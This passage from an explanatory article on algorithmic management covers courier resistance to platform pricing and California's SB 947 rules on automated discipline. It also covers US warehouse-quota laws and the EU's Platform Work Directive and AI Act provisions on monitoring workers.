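The same platform's response to rejected orders is more questionable. Couriers noticed that the fee rose when they turned an order down, so they rejected orders to push it up. The platform capped the fee at £45, and if couriers kept rejecting an order for more than 15 minutes, it told the customer that no riders were available. Some couriers were presumably bargaining over trips they would have accepted anyway, but others may have been refusing trips that paid too little for the time they took. The cap limits both, and it doesn't show the platform which trips it is underpaying for. The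 platform could start by comparing rejection rates for long and short trips that offer the same hourly pay.

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers who exploit gaps can end up strengthening the system that controls them, because platforms close each gap they find. The study relies on managers' accounts from 2023 and 2024, including five from people who had left their companies, so it is better evidence of how managers reason than of how often they are right. But it does show that a company can treat resistance only as evidence that its defences were too weak, without questioning its objective.

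### What the law requires

California's new law on automated discipline, Senate Bill 947, will make some of these choices for employers from July 2027. It requires a human to corroborate decisions that rely primarily on an automated system, and it bars the employer from using the system's output if the reviewer finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). This could matter to the stower, since a score that ignores the weight of the stock is arguably incomplete.

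The employer must also tell her in writing that it relied primarily on the system and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the system used. The employer may not use such a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. If a dispute reaches court, the employer has to prove that it followed the corroboration rules or didn't rely primarily on the system.

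The corroboration rule has a large gap because it lets the reviewer use the data that produced the score, as well as evidence such as witness interviews or the employee's work. A manager could therefore confirm a rate of 240 by checking the same scan log, without learning anything about its cause. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though courts can also order other remedies.

CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that stronger, earlier drafts of the bill would have given workers a copy of their last 12 months of data and let them sue for damages. The final version gives them only a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Legislators also replaced "worker" with "employee" in key provisions and removed most references to deactivation, the platforms' term for closing a worker's account. Couriers who work as independent contractors are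 therefore probably not covered.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the new bill, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. On the same day, Newsom signed one law restricting AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions and another generally prohibiting surveillance in workplace bathrooms, Xinhua reports.

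Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center said there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). California's warehouse-quota law is a partial exception. Employers may not punish a worker for missing a quota that leaves no time to use the bathroom, including reasonable walking time, or that prevents compliance with safety laws, according to a California Senate committee analysis. A stower who misses such a quota therefore has a legal defence as well as an explanation. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

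The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for couriers and other platform workers, including the self-employed, but it doesn't cover a warehouse that employs its stowers directly. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, and must not use those systems to put undue pressure on workers. These duties come closer than California's to making a company examine the target itself. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

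The EU's AI Act covers such a warehouse if its monitor counts as AI. The Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. Employers must assign competent people to oversee these systems and inform workers and their representatives before using them. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.
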